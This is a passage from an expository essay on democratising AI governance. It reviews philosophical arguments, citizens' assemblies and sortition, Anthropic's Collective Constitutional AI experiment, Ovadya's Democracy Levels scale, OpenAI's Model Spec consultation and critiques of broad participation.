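The proportionality principle helps to decide which matters a majority should control. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would leave matters that concern only one person to that person, and they do not count strong feelings alone as a stake, so the Catholics' dislike of a mosque would give them no power to block it. A majority would have little claim to stop someone translating private letters with AI, but a strong claim over the release of a model that could help people make toxins. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes democratic governance as particularly valuable for decisions with systemic effects on society. Ovadya also worked on the 2023 paper.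 Putting governance first is easier to defend for decisions of that kind than for every use of AI.

Masley also doubts that AI models would improve if the public voted on their values, a question that Seger and colleagues would open to democratic discussion. Masley's evidence includes a poll in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, positively than negatively. But Masley admits that respondents may not have known who Davis was. A poll also does not show what people would think after hearing evidence and discussing it.

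### Injustice and unequal power

Two philosophical papers from 2024 would change the argument. In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin (2024) judges democratisation by whether it reduces injustice. Drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, Lin argues that algorithmic injustice occurs when AI, together with social norms and institutions, systematically burdens large groups of people while giving others unearned benefits.

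Wider use of AI can help or harm people. Google's screening system for a diabetic eye disease can help patients in India, where eye doctors are scarce. But many American hospitals used an algorithm that gave Black patients less support, and the more hospitals use such a system, the more harm it does. Wider development can also do harm. If many new developers build on the same models and datasets, their products may repeatedly fail the same people. Lin is more hopeful about involving affected people in design, although companies often give them no power over decisions.

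Lin applies the test to governance too. Businesses can capture regulators, and majority rule can shut out marginalised groups, a danger Lin discusses partly through Johannes Himmelreich's case against wide participation. On Lin's view, then, governance would take precedence over access only if it reduced unjustified inequalities of power. In the invented vote, it would matter whether the 40 losers were already disadvantaged.

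Lin also rejects the paper's advice on wording. In Lin's view, speakers may keep calling wider use and development "democratisation" if they specify which they mean, because each can change who has power. Lin worries about "democracy washing", in which the general label shields a company's practices from scrutiny.

Lin's standard depends on which inequalities are unjustified, and people disagree about that. Seger and colleagues wanted democratic processes partly to handle such disagreements. Lin gives people grounds for criticising the result of a vote, but a society that disagrees about those grounds still needs a way to decide.

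Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that decisions about AI should be made democratically because developers should treat the people they affect as equals. They think this is a better reason than results or legitimacy. People who justify democratisation by its results, they argue, would have to give it up if another form of governance produced better ones. Those who appeal to legitimacy, they find, often explain how to democratise AI but not why.

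They support this partly with research on how people judge procedures. People value "voice", the opportunity to be heard, and "benevolence", decision-makers' clear willingness to consider their needs. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, learning how an algorithm divided goods did not make participants think it was fairer. Being able to try other divisions and discuss them did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may simply have discovered that the algorithm's division was the best available.

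Their other argument, which does not depend on perceptions, uses Young's idea of domination, in which some people can set the conditions of others' actions while the others have no comparable power over them. Social media algorithms can have this effect, as can the systems governments use to detect welfare fraud. Democratic control gives the affected people some power over the developer or agency. General laws are not enough, because they leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated work, for instance, would not mean that the public had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI.

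This would strengthen the third step of the paper's argument, since people would be owed a say even if it did not improve the decision. It would also make legitimacy harder to achieve. The 60–40 vote would be inadequate if nobody had taken the minority's views seriously, whatever its effect on total well-being. Wielinga and Buijsman hold that a fair procedure can sometimes matter more than a better outcome, but they give no rule for when it does. They also do not say what should happen if everyone gets a fair hearing and 60 people still want the release.

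They do add a reason to put governance ahead of participation in development. Marginalised people who help design a system can do a lot of work that mainly benefits its owner, whereas a share in governance gives them control. But the concern with domination also gives access a value that does not depend on a vote, because a restriction that protects the public from misuse may also leave users more dependent on the company that runs the model.

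## How could AI governance be made democratic, and has it been done?

The public could share in decisions about AI through existing democratic institutions, bodies that bring interest groups together, open consultations, or assemblies of randomly selected citizens. AI companies have consulted samples of the public, but in the best-documented cases they kept the final decision.

### Four families of methods

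Democratic countries already pass laws, run regulators and agree on technical standards. Seger and colleagues point out that adapting these institutions avoids much of the work of building new ones. One proposal would use the European Union's standard-setting organisations to work out what safe and responsible AI requires in different settings. Another would model an AI regulator on the US Food and Drug Administration. This approach can stall in existing political disputes, and it works only for decisions that stay within democratic countries.

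Multistakeholder bodies can work across borders because their members are organisations rather than voters. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities, civil-society groups and media organisations, has arranged agreements on generative AI among some of its members. Smaller bodies of this kind could review plans to release high-risk models. However, the Partnership's agreements are not binding, and someone has to choose which organisations take part.

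Open participatory processes let individuals contribute directly. Large public consultations are slow and expensive, so a lot of the work in this area concerns online platforms where people give opinions and vote on each other's proposals. Because participants mostly choose themselves, Seger and colleagues think the results may have only a weak claim to legitimacy.

Seger and colleagues present representative deliberation as a way to avoid both self-selection and the limits of national borders. Organisers replace volunteers with a small group that resembles the affected population, and they can draw that group from a town, a continent or the whole world.

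### How representative deliberation works

Seger and colleagues and Ovadya and colleagues describe much the same procedure:

1. A government, company or other authority sets the question and names the population that the group should represent.
2. Organisers, often an outside firm, choose members by sortition, which means random selection within categories such as age and region.
3. The members hear from experts and from people with a stake in the outcome.
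4. They discuss the question and draft recommendations.
5. The members alone settle the final text. Interest groups and the wider public can contribute ideas and evidence, but they do not decide.
6. The authority decides what to do with the recommendations, unless it agreed beforehand to follow them.

Snohomish County in Washington State used an assembly of this kind to consider how local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends. They discussed bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental footprint of data centres and how AI could improve county services. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

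A made-up example shows why it matters how participants are selected. Suppose a fifth of a town's adults strongly oppose an AI system, and they are five times as likely as other adults to attend an open meeting. They would then make up 56% of attendees. A random group of 40 adults would include about eight of them, or 20%. The opponents might be right, but the open meeting wouldn't show what the town as a whole thought.

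Sortition reduces this problem without removing it. People can refuse an invitation, and those who accept may care more about AI than those who don't. Organisers can balance a group by age or region, but not easily by interest in AI. Even if nobody refused, the number of opponents in a group of 40 would vary by chance, usually between 3 and 13. Seger and colleagues define legitimacy as acceptance, so the people who were not selected must also know about the group and trust it.

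Some advocates want to use the method worldwide. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI labs and national governments. Independence would make the assembly harder for either to steer, but it would still need labs or governments to carry out its decisions.

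### An early test: Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested whether a developer could train a language model on rules that the public had written. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Siddarth worked on as well as "Democratising AI". The experiment builds on Anthropic's existing method, Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles in plain language (a "constitution") and train the model to prefer responses that fit them.

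The team recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. They also excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. This left out people whom AI may affect as much as anyone else.

Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. The team supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could write their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

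To choose among these, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. The score of a statement *s* was the estimated probability that a member of group A would agree with it, multiplied by the same probability for group B:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.72 and just miss the cut-off of 0.723. The team arrived at this cut-off only because they took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

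Multiplying the probabilities protects a minority from being outvoted if it is large enough to form a group. In the earlier invented vote, 60 people gained from a model's release and 40 lost. If the software put the winners and losers in separate groups, releasing the model would score 1 × 0 = 0, and withholding it would also score 0. The measure identifies common ground but leaves out the questions that divide people, which are the ones where a legitimate process matters most.

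Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The "Standard" model used Anthropic's constitution and the "Public" model used the participants'. The two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

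The Public model showed less social bias than the Standard model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two performed almost equally on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant difference in harm. It is unclear which model did better on harm, because the score is labelled "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the results table.

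The Public model's answers on a test of political opinion were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The team attributes this to the model declining more often to give an opinion, which fits the public's wish for impartiality. The model answered questions of evidence more readily. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

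The experiment showed that a developer can train a model on publicly chosen principles without a noticeable loss of ability. But the team had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so the experiment did not show whether the public got what it asked for. The team also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Participants voted individually online, without the expert hearings and long discussions of a citizens' assembly. The Odyssean Institute's *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* quotes statements such as "AI should be more convenient" as signs that participants knew too little about the task and the technology.

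### Who keeps the decision?

A company can consult a representative group and then ignore it. Ovadya and colleagues designed their Democracy Levels to show when this happens. For each type of decision, they check whether a democratic process or the original authority performs each of five roles: informing the decision, specifying it in full, making it binding, starting the process, and setting the rules for future processes.

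| Level | What the democratic process does | What the company or government keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | All the decisions |
| L1 | Makes recommendations | It chooses when to consult, what to ask and how to use the answer |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect by default | It can amend or veto the decision, but only in a way fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | It chooses when to start a process and what question to put, and can set aside only what proves infeasible |
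| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition arises, such as a planned model release | It sets the condition and the range of decisions covered |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes | Nothing within the agreed range |

Ovadya and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI was arguably a move from L0 to L1. The project informed Anthropic's work, and the company later used one of the public's clauses in training a deployed model. To reach L2, Anthropic would have needed to set rules in advance for editing and rejecting the public's statements. A binding promise to adopt the result would have made the project L3.

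A high level does not guarantee a good process. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4 for those decisions, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only inform the company, so they are at L1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately from level, considering whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can legally and technically bind itself, and whether the public trusts the process. They warn that handing power to a poor process could commit an organisation to a bad decision.

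These are qualitative judgments, and the level alone does not show how important the decisions are. A company could give the public binding control over its chatbot's tone while deciding alone which models to release. Anyone using the scale to judge a company needs to ask which decisions the rating covers.

OpenAI ran a similar consultation in 2025 on its Model Spec, the document setting out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to difficult prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying the Spec. Where they disagreed, researchers drafted changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants. The consultation counts as L1 under the definitions of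 Ovadya and colleagues.

The Odyssean Institute complains that such exercises look more like market research than democracy, because the labs set the agenda and can ignore the answers. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, discuss a related worry, "participation-washing", in which a company uses the appearance of public involvement to legitimise what it does for profit. They argue that real control would include the power to refuse a system altogether, which participants rarely have.

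The complaint is correct about who held power at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies used some of what they heard, so the consultations were not useless, but the participants could not make the companies use the rest.

### The choices that come before

Both consultations concerned how a model should respond to users. By that stage, developers have already made many decisions, usually in small groups. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) examine development stage by stage, from whether to build a system for a given purpose, through the choice of data, labels, architecture and training objectives, to the system's behaviour once people are using it. They argue that affected people have conflicting preferences at each stage, and that developers usually combine these implicitly or not at all.

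Bachmann and colleagues propose treating these choices as problems in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Researchers have long studied how to elect a committee or divide a budget, and deciding how much training data to take from each language resembles dividing a budget. The theory also supplies formal tests for a decision rule. A common one is that an option should never lose because it gained supporters. They would apply such tests both to individual stages and to the finished system, which they model as a rule that turns people's preferences into outcomes.

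This would give auditors a more exact way to check how far a system responds to the public. But Bachmann and colleagues do not propose a particular institution, and a formal rule cannot settle whose preferences should count or how heavily. They suggest deciding that democratically too, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

### The case against broad participation

Some critics think that the public should take part less, or at least differently. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, and makes five objections:

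1. The demand has weak grounds, because AI does not create the kind of power that needs this form of democratic approval.
2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing ways of governing AI.
3. Participation takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so that the public overlooks some problems and creates new ones.
5. It is the wrong response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that motivate the demand.

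Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of administration (the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions), not leave AI to companies. For example, a regulator that approves medical AI could be required to publish its reasons and answer patients' objections, without the public voting on each product.

Seger and colleagues cite Himmelreich's article but do not answer it. The citation appears where they recommend using existing institutions to avoid redundancy, so they accept part of the second objection. Their preference for small representative groups also makes the third less serious, because assembling 40 people costs less than assembling 40,000. They do not address the first and fifth objections, although these challenge the reason for wanting participation.

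Maas and Moreno Inglés reply to the first objection. They describe Himmelreich as arguing that participation is worth the burden where a power coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a cooperative system, and that AI itself does none of these. They answer that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts rely on it. They add that the effects of AI are inseparable from those of the society that uses it.

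The point about opting out is a persuasive reason for some public control, but it does not show that the control should be participatory. People cannot easily opt out of the electricity grid either, and most democracies govern it through regulators. Ovadya and colleagues argue for going beyond regulators because AI developers have more of the relevant information than governments and can act faster, and because the risks cross borders. They think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when it affects third parties who cannot reasonably avoid the effects and the effects are large enough to make doing so worthwhile.

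New technology might lower that cost. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that interview people and then deliberate on their behalf. Most of the 746 human participants preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred being represented by an agent to giving their views to a single AI system. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single system and taking part directly. People who took part directly were talking to four AI agents, so the study did not compare the method with a human assembly. In a separate set of 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Using agents could therefore favour people who know how to instruct them.

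In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight plausible-sounding arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have drawbacks. In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann answers two common objections. The first is that democracies decide badly because they are slow, divided and vulnerable to misinformation. Zimmermann replies that control by corporate boards is worse, and that the faults of democratic institutions are a reason to repair them. The second is that a few companies already have too much control for the public to regain it. Zimmermann calls this fatalism self-fulfilling, because the companies will keep their power if the public remains passive.

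Himmelreich favours better public administration over corporate control, so the reply about corporate boards does not refute him. His alternative is compatible with Zimmermann's practical advice that journalists and activists should expose agreements between technology companies and public bodies while citizens can still influence them. In Germany, for instance, police in Hesse and Bavaria use software from the American company Palantir under the names HessenData and VeRA, which conceal its origin.
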